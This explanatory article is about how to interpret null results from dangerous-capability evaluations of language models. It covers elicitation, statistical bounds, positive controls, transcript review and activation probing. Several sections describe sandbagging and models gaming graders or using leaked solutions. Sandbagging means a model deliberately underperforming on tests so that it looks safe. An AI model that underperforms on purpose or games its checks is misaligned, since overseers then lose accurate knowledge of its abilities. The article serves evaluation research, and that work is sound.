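# Forecasting dangerous capabilities that an AI model's evaluations do not show

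## What a negative capability evaluation leaves open

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. Developers and government institutes run these evaluations on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. A capability here means what a model can do on a stated task under stated conditions, as distinct from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. A null result means that the model showed no sign of the capability tested.

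A null result applies to one model under one set of conditions, and those conditions can change after release as users find better prompts, write better software around the model or train it further. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper on methods for bringing out hidden abilities, cites numerous cases in which people drew latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. Anyone who relies on a null result therefore has to judge how likely people are to draw out such capabilities from that model later.

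In an invented case, a developer must decide whether to publish a language model for anyone to download. Its evaluators give the model one attempt at each of 30 offensive cyber tasks. Each task requires the model to find and exploit a flaw planted in a practice computer system, and the model solves none of them. Another team examines the numbers that the model computes internally while it reads program code. From those numbers, a simple statistical test can tell code with a security flaw from safe code far better than chance. The model therefore seems to carry information about flaws that it never managed to exploit. The developer still has to estimate how likely it is that somebody else will get the model to solve such tasks.

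### How evaluators arrive at a score

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The model produces an output by combining the input text with those weights through many layers of arithmetic. The second team examined the intermediate results, called activations, which change with every input. In fine-tuning, an engineer changes the weights by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a few hundred worked solutions to security exercises. A scaffold, which leaves the weights unchanged, is ordinary software around the model that lets it run commands, keep notes, read error messages and try again.

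Clymer's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, divides a capability evaluation into four steps. Evaluators specify a measure of the risk, construct a proxy task that resembles the dangerous activity, elicit the model's performance on the proxy, and extrapolate from that performance to the risk. In the invented case, the risk measure might be the number of organisations that an unskilled attacker could break into within a year with the model's help. Nobody can test that directly, so the proxy task uses the 30 practice systems.

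Elicitation, the third step, is any procedure meant to bring out a model's best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models, lists several techniques, including prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, scaffolds, and sampling many answers to keep the best. Citing earlier research, the institute says such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. If the gains are as large on the cyber tasks, replacing a crude scaffold with a good one could improve results as much as moving to a newer generation of model.

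Evaluators also have to choose which items to include, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its outputs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what the model could do with a suitable one. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a result depends jointly on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model (the assumed attacker and aim) and the sampling of trials. Changing any of the last four can change the result even if the model stays the same.

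Developers' elicitation methods vary enough to affect comparisons of published results. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had reported. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at each cyber challenge and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, and Google DeepMind used between 10 and 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. These developers may have used some without reporting them, but outsiders cannot interpret a score of zero without knowing what was tried.

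A score from a sound test is a lower bound on a model's capability, because a model that solves a task under the test's conditions can solve it. But a risk assessment needs an upper bound, so Clymer defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on what the model will achieve in a particular deployment. A test score approximates that upper bound only if the elicitation is good.

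### Four explanations of a null result

The simplest explanation is that the model lacks the capability. The invented model may recognise a flawed piece of code and still be unable to turn the flaw into a working intrusion, because that also requires working out how to reach the flaw, writing the exploit and noticing why an attempt failed. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) uses the term "inability arguments" for attempts to show that a capability is absent. It separates direct arguments, which test the dangerous action itself, from indirect ones, which show that the model lacks some skill the action requires. The activation tests weaken one indirect argument, that the model cannot tell vulnerable code from safe code, but the lack of any other required skill could still explain the zero.

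Researchers disagree about when a capability counts as absent. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if the model's average performance, over a range of questions and prompts, stays significantly above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. It calls a capability latent if prompting or a change to the activations brings it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. The distinction between latent and absent is hard to apply in practice. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that can add but not multiply. If a long enough prompt explains and demonstrates how to multiply by repeated addition, the model can then multiply. It is unclear whether the prompt revealed an ability or taught one, and the field has no agreed definition of capability that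 would settle the question.

Alternatively, the model may have the capability, but the evaluation failed to elicit it. The scaffold may have cut off long outputs, a tool may have been missing, or the model may have needed a second attempt. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, shows how easily a broken set-up can be mistaken for good behaviour. On a subset of 200 cases, removing the screenshots cut the average rate of unsafe actions from 13.0% to 4.1%. The agents had not become more cautious, but their rate of failing to do anything useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%.

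An older experiment shows the same gap in models during training. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small image generators on coloured shapes, then asked for small blue circles, a combination missing from the training data. With ordinary prompts, some training runs produced it after about 8,000 training steps and others never did. When the researchers adjusted the models' internal numbers directly, every run produced it from about 6,000 steps. Toy image models are weak evidence about cyber skill, but the result shows that a model can have a capability before ordinary prompts elicit it.

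A third possibility is refusal. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and a model that declines all 30 tasks scores the same zero as one that tries and fails. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, therefore measures hazardous knowledge, resistance to misuse and the harm in the answers separately and does not add them up. Open refusals are easy to find in the model's transcripts, but safety training can also suppress a skill without any visible refusal. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* notes that a benchmark would then indicate that the skill is absent.

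The last explanation is sandbagging, deliberate underperformance by the model on an evaluation. A model might do this because it has inferred that poor results make it look safe. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, add the more mundane possibilities that a bad actor could train the behaviour in, or that a developer could train away explicit refusals and leave hidden underperformance in their place. In principle, a score well below chance on a multiple-choice test is a sign of sandbagging, because a model that knew nothing would score at about chance, and consistently avoiding the right answers requires knowing them. This sign is unreliable, however. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform drifted towards particular answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. Open-ended cyber tasks offer no such sign, because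 guessing already scores about zero and a lower score isn't possible.

### What further elicitation can tell apart

Suppose the evaluators in the invented case then repair the scaffold, allow 20 attempts and also run a "helpful-only" version of the model, one that wasn't trained to refuse. If the repaired scaffold or extra attempts produce successes, the first evaluation missed a capability. If only the helpful-only version succeeds, safety training probably caused the zero, through refusals or a less visible suppression of the capability. Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, evaluation teams are to have access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower a capability estimate.

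It is hard to tell whether a model is sandbagging or the evaluation simply missed a capability. Taylor and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some trained to underperform under certain conditions and some benign, and had a second team try to identify which were which. The second team classified one of the five correctly without training the models and two with training. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the evaluation task restored full performance in every underperforming model, but it sometimes improved the benign models too, so a higher score did not show that a model had been sandbagging. Underperformance that researchers install by training may also be easier to remove than a strategy a model develops by itself.

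Fine-tuning also does not cleanly separate a missing capability from the other explanations. If the invented model goes from 0 to 12 solved tasks after fine-tuning on a thousand worked examples, the examples may have taught it the skill. If every attempt fails, all four explanations remain possible, though the ones that the attempts would probably have exposed become less likely. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* states that prompting and fine-tuning can reveal capabilities but cannot rigorously establish that a model lacks one.

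It may be unclear whether fine-tuning taught the model the skill or revealed one it already had, and whether the model had been hiding it. This ambiguity matters a great deal to a company worried about what the model will do unprompted on the company's servers, but not to an attacker who has the model's weights and a good set of examples.

### Whose performance the elicitation bounds

Clymer uses this difference to separate two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that a human adversary could get out of a model by modifying it or interacting with it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerously the model itself might perform if inputs in deployment trigger behaviour that the evaluation did not. The techniques overlap heavily, and for both purposes evaluators replace the person or model they cannot trust with a stand-in that is at least as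 dangerous.

Developers represent human adversaries with a red team, a group of people asked to play the attacker. Whether the red team is an adequate substitute depends on its labour and skill. Clymer gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be both more numerous and more skilled than the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists. The AI Security Institute notes that attackers differ in their technical ability to apply elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their computing resources. A red team matched to a bored teenager would therefore be too weak to represent an intelligence service.

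The stand-in for the model is a version prompted or trained to do its best, or its worst. Evaluators have to argue that their procedure would have removed whatever held the original model back, because headcount does not help in judging this stand-in. Helpful-only training would probably remove harm aversion, because the aversion would show up across many tasks and the training would correct it. But sandbagging confined to a few strategically important tasks might never appear in training. In Clymer's example, ten dangerous tasks are split at random into five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms only on one of the test tasks, the training would not have corrected it.

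The two purposes also differ in the period an evaluation must cover. A red team can represent current attackers using current methods, but Redwood Research concedes that probably no developer can assemble a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community over the coming years. Developers can repeat the evaluation as methods improve. If they have kept the weights secure, they can also respond to the new results, but they cannot withdraw a model whose weights they have published.

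### From a vague question to a forecast

In the invented case, the question "Can anyone elicit the capability?" has no usable answer. With no limit on effort, it becomes hard to separate from whether someone could train a capable system starting from these weights. Evidence also does little to answer it. Kaur argues that, where harmful outputs are rare, a null result is almost equally probable whether or not some elicitation procedure could produce the output, and that more prompts do not change this. In a forum exchange, *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?*, one participant said that nobody can give strict guarantees about future elicitation, but a forecaster can give a probability distribution over capabilities, and a developer can agree beforehand to treat the model differently if, say, the 95% upper bound crosses a threshold.

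A forecast of that kind needs a named actor, a budget, a date, a fixed model and a score. In the invented case, for example, suppose three experienced security engineers receive the weights and $50,000 of computation, and may use any method published by 1 October 2027. What is the probability that by that date they get this model to solve at least 6 of 30 fresh tasks of the same kind? The tasks must be fresh because fine-tuning on the original 30 could produce memorised answers. The engineers may fine-tune the model, and the altered copy still counts as the same model, but a successor trained by the developer does not. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluation measured and the best score a stated effort could obtain. Since the first evaluation measured zero, the gap here equals the score the engineers reach.

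The forecast is conditional on the engineers trying. A forecast that some criminal group will do this by October 2027 depends on the group's interest as well as the model's capability, and if no incident occurred, it could be because attempts failed or because nobody tried. But a developer can test the conditional forecast by paying a red team to make the attempt.

Once the outcome is known, anyone can score the forecast. One common rule, the Brier score, takes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. A forecaster who said 10% scores 0.01 if the engineers fail and 0.81 if they succeed, while one who said 50% scores 0.25 either way. Lower scores are better, but a single outcome may be luck, so telling good forecasters from bad requires an average over many models and tasks. Even before the outcome is known, a forecaster's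 probabilities must be consistent with each other. If the engineers could ignore extra money, a larger budget cannot lower their probability of success. A later deadline cannot lower it either, and requiring 12 tasks instead of 6 cannot increase it.

All of this concerns weights that already exist. Forecasts about a developer's next model require stronger assumptions. They commonly rest on precursor capabilities, which are easier skills that should appear before the dangerous ones and so give warning. *Declare and Justify* (2024) lists the conditions for this to work: the dangerous skill must really require the precursor, evaluators must elicit the precursor adequately, and the gap in training computation between the two must be wide enough for a scheduled evaluation to fall inside it. No method exists to predict the size of that gap, or even whether there is one. *What AI evaluations for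 preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) adds that a common cause could produce both skills at once, with no period of warning. A forecast about an existing model does not require guesses about an unseen training run, but it still assumes adequate elicitation, and it is also uncertain how far other people's methods will improve by the date in the forecast question.

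## How much a null result rules out

In the invented case, the language model solved none of its 30 cyber tasks. A model that can solve some tasks of this kind may still score zero by chance. Suppose it would solve 5% of a large pool of such tasks under the same conditions, and the evaluators drew their 30 at random from that pool. It would then fail any given task with probability 0.95 and all 30 with probability 0.95^30, or about 21%.

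### The bound from zero successes

If a model fails 30 tasks in a row, an evaluator can find an upper bound U on its success rate by calculating the rate at which 30 straight failures would have a 5% probability, the conventional threshold. Solving (1 − U)^30 = 0.05 gives U = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. At any higher rate, the model would have had a more than 95% chance of solving at least one task.

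The calculation is the zero-success case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method for proportions. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small U the logarithm of 1 − U is about −U, so U is roughly 3/n for n tasks. Kaur credits this approximation, the "rule of three", to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published it in a medical journal in 1983. It gives 10% for 30 tasks and 1% for 300. Smaller rates take many more trials to exclude. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, gives 2,995 as the number of trials without a single event needed for a bound below 0.1%.

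The usual error bar, based on the normal distribution, fails when a model has zero successes. Its width depends on the observed success rate, so it shrinks to zero and suggests certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such error bars for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items, and describes Clopper-Pearson as an exact alternative whose intervals are often somewhat wide.

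The 95% describes how often the method works over many repeated evaluations. It is not the probability that this model's true rate is below 9.5%, because calculating that requires a prior, meaning a probability assigned before the test. With no successes, the lower end of the interval is always zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes for harmful outputs. The invented result is therefore compatible with a model that can never solve such a task and with one that solves nearly one in ten. Even a 5% success rate might be enough for an attacker who can try the model on a hundred systems.

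The bound also applies only to the pool the tasks came from. Kaur shows that a zero on one distribution of inputs places no limit on the rate under another, unless the evaluator can argue that the two are linked. If real company networks differ from the practice systems in ways that affect the model's performance, the 9.5% bound does not apply to them.

### Tasks that fail together

The formula assumes independent tasks. Suppose the developer's evaluators built the 30 tasks from six templates, with five variants each, and that a model that can solve one variant can solve all five. The evaluation then contains only six independent trials, and the bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%.

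Most cases lie between these extremes. Survey statisticians correct for clustering with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between items within a cluster. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 30 tasks carry about as much information as 10 independent ones, and the bound is about 26%. Kaur cautions that using the reduced number in the exact formula gives only a rough approximation, and recommends a statistical model that represents the dependence directly. Positive correlation weakens the bound because it makes a score of zero more likely at any given success rate.

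Repeated attempts raise the same problem. If evaluators make 20 attempts at each of the 30 tasks and all 600 fail, they can't rely on the 0.5% bound that the rule of three seems to give, because a model that doesn't know the one trick a task requires will fail that task 20 times for the same reason. Kaur finds a related ambiguity in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older chatbot. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Readers can use that count to estimate the rate per prompt, but not the rate per response, which is what users would encounter.

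### From the bound to a likelihood ratio

A forecaster needs to know how much the zero result should lower the probability that the capability is present. In the invented forecast, "present" can mean that the three engineers, with $50,000 of computation, could get the model to solve at least 6 of 30 fresh tasks.

Let q1 be the chance that one trial of the evaluation's own procedure produces a success if the capability is present, and q0 the chance if it is absent. One failure has probability 1 − q1 in the first case and 1 − q0 in the second. If the trials are independent, n failures have probability (1 − q1)^n and (1 − q0)^n. The likelihood ratio of the null result is the first divided by the second:

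[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n

A forecaster multiplies this ratio by the prior odds that the capability is present. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 almost rules out the capability.

How far a score of zero on 30 tasks should move a forecaster depends on q1. With q0 = 0 and q1 = 0.05, the ratio is 0.21, so a forecaster who started at 50% should move to about 18%. With q1 = 0.01, the ratio is 0.74, and the forecaster should move only to about 43%. With q1 = 0.3, the ratio is about 0.00002, which practically settles the question. Even if the engineers could reach 6 tasks out of 30, q1 could easily be 1% rather than 20%, because they have months, money and fine-tuning, whereas the evaluators made one attempt per task.

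The chance of success without the capability, q0, is not always zero. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own agent evaluation logs and found models that had come across leaked solutions or gamed the automatic grader. If leaks or grader gaming would produce a success in 2% of trials, a null result with q1 = 0.05 has a ratio of 0.39 instead of 0.21. Kaur considers q0 harder to estimate than q1 and suggests using an upper bound on it, which errs towards treating the null result as weaker evidence.

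Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where one bit halves or doubles the odds. A single null replication of a procedure with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1 cuts the odds by a factor of nine, which is 3.17 bits. A passive benchmark, which is a fixed list of prompts, needs about 4,400 prompts to match that if its q1 is 1 in 1,000 and its q0 is 1 in 2,000. The paper is a preprint, and Kaur says that the rates are illustrative and do not describe any published procedure. The contrast also depends on the rival hypothesis. If the benchmark's q0 were zero, about 2,200 prompts would be enough.

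A replication in this comparison is a whole campaign, in which a skilled tester adapts each probe to the model's previous answer, so a hundred probes in one campaign count as one trial. A second trial means starting again with another operator or random seed and carrying nothing over, which may take weeks. A high success rate does not by itself make a campaign informative. At q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.85, five failed campaigns together provide 2.92 bits, less than one failure of the procedure with q0 = 0.1.

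Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the furthest any single result could shift the odds under a fixed testing budget. On a passive benchmark, the most reassuring result is zero harms, so the ceiling on reassurance is the likelihood ratio of a zero at the largest size the budget allows. Kaur sets that size at 100,000 independent prompts and compares a harm rate p with half that rate. If p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a zero cannot halve the odds of the higher rate. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

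How low the ratio must go depends on how bad an unsafe release would be compared with an unnecessary delay. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and regards the unsafe release as 100 times as bad. That regulator should require a ratio of 0.01 or less. In the invented case, with q1 = 0.05 and q0 = 0, the model would have to attempt 90 independent tasks and fail them all.

### Estimating q1 on a positive control

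Evaluators cannot measure q1 on the model under test because they do not yet know whether it has the capability. They can instead run the same procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the capability, and count how often it succeeds. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the resulting rate, which is needed to weigh a null result. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models, advises evaluators to check their procedure on a reference model. It also suggests trying a password-locked model, which reveals a capability only when the prompt contains a password.

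The success rate measured on the control has sampling error. If a campaign succeeds in 9 of 10 runs on the control, the estimate of q1 is 0.9, but the 95% lower bound is about 0.61. With q0 at 0.1, a null result on the target provides 3.2 bits of evidence if q1 is 0.9, but only 1.2 bits if q1 is 0.61.

Differences between the control and the target can matter more. Suppose the control is an older or smaller model that stops improving after a modest number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The evaluators may conclude that their token limit is high enough, even though a newer target would need far more to show what it can do. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models gain more from larger token budgets. Raising one recent model's budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens extended the cyber tasks it could reliably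 complete from those that take a person about 40 minutes to those that take about four hours.

Training can produce a similar mismatch. A control fine-tuned on security exercises may have learned the exact command format the scaffold expects, while the target has the security knowledge but keeps getting the format wrong. The target may also have habits that the control lacks. Redwood Research gives the example of imitating people, which could make a model copy a human approach to a task when another would suit it better. If the target recognises that it is being tested and underperforms, while the control does its best, the control's success rate is very weak evidence about the target.

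In each of these examples, the control gives too high an estimate of q1 for the target, which makes the null result look stronger than it is. The estimate can also be too low, if the scaffold suits the control worse than the target. Overestimates seem more likely in practice, because evaluators usually learn that a control has the capability by seeing it succeed with tools like their own.

### What more trials cannot fix

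Adding more independent tasks to an evaluation reduces sampling error, which comes from chance in which tasks were chosen, but it does not fix weak elicitation, which can make the model fail every task for the same reason.

A small addition to the formula makes the difference visible. Let w be the probability that, even though the capability is present, the procedure cannot bring it out on any task, perhaps because the scaffold cuts off long outputs. Let q be the success rate when the procedure does work. With q0 = 0, the likelihood ratio of n failures becomes

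w + (1 − w)(1 − q)^n

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first does not change. If w is 0.2 and q is 0.3, the ratio is about 0.20 after 30 tasks and still about 0.20 after 3,000. A forecaster who began at 50% would drop to about 17% after 30 tasks, and adding more tasks would barely lower that. Repairing the scaffold so that w falls to 0.05 would lower the forecast to about 5% with the original 30 tasks.

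Sandbagging also limits how much null results can rule out. Kaur argues that if a model adopts a single policy once it infers that it is being tested, that policy affects every result, so the results combined can provide no more evidence than the policy allows. Confidence intervals computed from the scores will not reflect this limit, because the calculation takes the evaluation procedure as given.

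### Finding the fault in the transcripts

Evaluators can reduce part of w by reading the transcript, which records the instructions, the model's messages and commands, and the replies from the tools. METR separates spurious failures, which a bug fix or a little training would remove, from real ones with no obvious remedy. Its guidelines tell evaluators to fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, to patch it and continue, or to count the run as a success. METR describes its recommendations as reasoned guesses that it had not tested in a full evaluation.

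Broken tasks often leave clear signs in the logs. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists error messages such as "command not found", connection timeouts, denied permissions and truncated tool output. A faulty scorer is harder to spot, because the transcript ends in a correct answer that the software marked wrong. METR expects success to be high on the easiest tasks and to fall as difficulty rises, so a low score on easy tasks also points to a problem with the set-up. In the invented case, the evaluators should add a few tasks that the model ought to solve. If it fails those as well, the 30 zeros may be due only to a missing program.

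Refusals can be just as frequent. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts by agents built on nine models at 71 offensive cyber tasks. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off the provider's policy filter in 30%. Such a filter sits outside the model and may leave only a missing reply, which a search for apologies would not find. *FUSE* recorded silent drops of up to 78.6% in its tests of commercial models. Several agents gave up instead, with about 30% of their messages stating, in effect, that the task was unsolvable with the information provided.

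Dubois and colleagues looked into refusals after a model did unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges. In low-scoring transcripts, the agent声 declined key steps as too dangerous or stopped halfway. Searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals because different models phrased them differently. They therefore had a language model classify whole transcripts, and they advise checking its labels against human ones. If 12 of the 30 attempts in the invented example turn out to be refusals, only 18 genuine failures remain and the bound rises from 9.5% to about 15%. Even that bound is optimistic if the model refused the tasks closest to a real attack, because the other 18 are then not a fair sample.

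Large differences between runs of the same task are a sign that evaluators have made too few attempts. One run may come close while another goes astray in the first few commands. If a model solves a task 10% of the time, a single attempt will usually fail, but 20 independent attempts have about an 88% chance of including at least one success. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that letting a model submit repeatedly improved results on all five non-cyber benchmarks they tested. An attacker can usually see whether an exploit worked and try again, so a test that allows only one attempt does not represent an attack well.

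If the token budget is too small, a run ends while the model is still making progress. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with the security firm Irregular in which models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Evaluators can usually check for this by plotting the success rate against tokens used to see whether it is still rising at the limit, but the plot does not help with a null result, because a line at zero is flat whether the model has stalled or is one step from its first success. McFadyen and colleagues add that a cap on turns or a timeout can create a false plateau. Raising the limit is fairly cheap. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 each on average, so 20 attempts at each of the 30 tasks would cost about $6,000, well within the $50,000 allowed to the engineers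 in the forecast.

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a model that fails at the first command gets the same zero as one that fails at the last. Transcripts show how far each attempt got and which skill the model lacked, and some evaluations also score milestones. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a practice network meant to measure skill at attacking industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so its failure to complete the network was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

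## Testing what a model represents internally

In the invented case, a separate team found that the model's activations carry information about security flaws, even though the model solved none of its 30 cyber tasks. Researchers call such information an internal representation and usually look for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression trained on the activations. A probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the model's skill, so how much the team's finding should change a forecast depends on what its probe responded to.

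### Training a probe on vulnerable code

To train a probe, researchers first choose a property and collect inputs whose labels they know. In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) studied whether eight open models, with 6.7 to 15 billion weights, represent the difference between vulnerable and safe C code. Their main data set contains 1,618 pairs from repairs to real software, with the code before each repair labelled vulnerable and the code after it labelled safe. The two versions share an author, a project and most of their lines, so a probe cannot succeed by recognising a careless programmer's style.

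The researchers then ran every sample through each model and recorded the activations at several layers. Every token produces its own list of a few thousand numbers, but the probe needs one list per sample, so they either kept the last token's list or averaged over all the tokens. They compressed each list to 50 numbers and fitted a logistic regression:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the compressed list, w holds one weight for each number in it, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the code is vulnerable. Fitting adjusts w and b so that the probe assigns high probabilities to the correct labels, with a penalty on large weights. The language model's own weights stay fixed.

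The last step is to test the probe on code it has not seen. Melo and colleagues put both versions of a pair in either the training set or the test set, because the versions are nearly identical and a probe trained on one might match the other to it. They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen vulnerable sample higher than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

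The best AUROC was only about 0.65. Vulnerable samples were on average 20% longer than safe ones, but correcting for length left the result almost unchanged. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network did not improve it. Probes that distinguished one type of flaw from another reached a median AUROC of 0.877, so the activations seem to reflect what a piece of code does more clearly than whether it is safe.

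The same activations were much more informative for comparing vulnerable code with its repaired version. Subtracting the average activations of safe code from those of vulnerable code gives a direction. In 87–88% of unseen pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along this direction than the repaired one. Suppose a file parser scores 5.0 along the direction before its repair and 4.8 after it, while a logging routine scores 2.0 and 1.8. The direction orders both pairs correctly, but no single threshold separates the vulnerable versions from the safe ones, because the kind of program affects the score more than the flaw does. An attacker looking for a flaw in unfamiliar code has no repaired version to compare it with.

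Melo and colleagues also concede that the direction may partly reflect signs of editing in general, since every safe sample is also the later version. To check this, they would need pairs from edits unrelated to security, but such pairs are scarce for C.

It is unclear whether probes detect vulnerable code better in larger models. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) reports that they do, but Melo and colleagues found almost no difference between their smaller and larger models. The invented team's probe did far better than chance, which would make it stronger than Melo and colleagues' probes for isolated code, so the team should first check why.

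### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe is a trained model, and with enough capacity and examples it may learn the labels without much help from the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They tested probes that predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word.

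A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real labels, but the network could have done nearly as well by memorising words.

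The random labels have to be learnable through the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a chain of reasoning would succeed. Transplants from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on them. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another. For vulnerable code, the hypothetical team could give each software project a random label. A probe that learned those labels easily could recognise projects, and might be doing so on the real task too.

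Selectivity is an imperfect measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses prompts instead of a separate classifier. The method learned random labels with 74.48% accuracy, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech, so it appeared to be the least selective method in the comparison. Other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite, and the paper questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on a random task. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes only that when selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether the probe used spurious features or the intended ones.

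### Measuring how easily a probe learns

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) scores a probe by the length of a message instead of by its accuracy. A hypothetical sender and receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels, which it must transmit in as few bits as possible. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log2 p bits, so confident correct predictions add few bits to the message and confident mistakes add many.

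In the online version of the method, the sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next, retraining as more labels arrive. With K possible labels, the total length is

L = t1 log2 K − Σ log2 p(next block | labels sent so far)

where t1 is the size of the first block and the sum runs over the remaining blocks.

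Suppose the invented team has 1,000 samples, each vulnerable or safe. Encoding the labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. If a probe trained on the first 100 samples then gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the first 100 labels take 100 bits and the other 900 take about 0.15 bits each, for a total of about 237 bits. If the probe stays at 0.5 until it has seen 800 samples and then reaches 0.9, the total is about 830 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the first needed far fewer examples, which suggests that the activations represent the property in a much more regular form.

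Voita and Titov applied this to the control task for parts of speech. On one layer of ELMo, their probe reached 97.5% accuracy on the real labels and 91.9% on the random ones, but the message was 96 kilobits long for the real labels and 515 for the random ones. On the lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real labels still needed a shorter message. The ranking by message length stayed the same across different probe sizes, so researchers did not have to tune the probe by hand to see a difference.

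### Surface cues and untrained networks

A probe may learn a regular pattern other than the intended one. If vulnerable samples contained a certain function name more often than safe ones, a probe could learn the name quickly, score well and produce a short message. Random labels would not expose this, because they test memorisation. *The Illusion of Intent* examined probes that detected malicious requests with an AUROC of 1.0. After the researchers removed the most telling words, the AUROC fell below 0.10, which means the probes ranked harmless prompts above malicious ones more than 90% of the time.

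As another check, researchers can train the same probe on an untrained network, which has random weights and so has learned nothing about the property. Hewitt and Liang trained a linear probe on a network whose context-processing layers had random weights, and it still labelled parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% on a trained ELMo layer. A team that reported only the trained network's score would have credited training for accuracy that the probe could mostly get from the identity of the words.

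Newer models show the same effect. In an unreviewed online write-up, Maruyama and Pace compared 39 training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, an open language model. Directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts reached an AUROC of about 0.9 even at the earliest checkpoints. When a language model reworded the test prompts without changing their meaning, scores at those checkpoints dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8. Later checkpoints did better on the reworded prompts, which suggests that the model eventually learned a representation more general than a list of telltale words.

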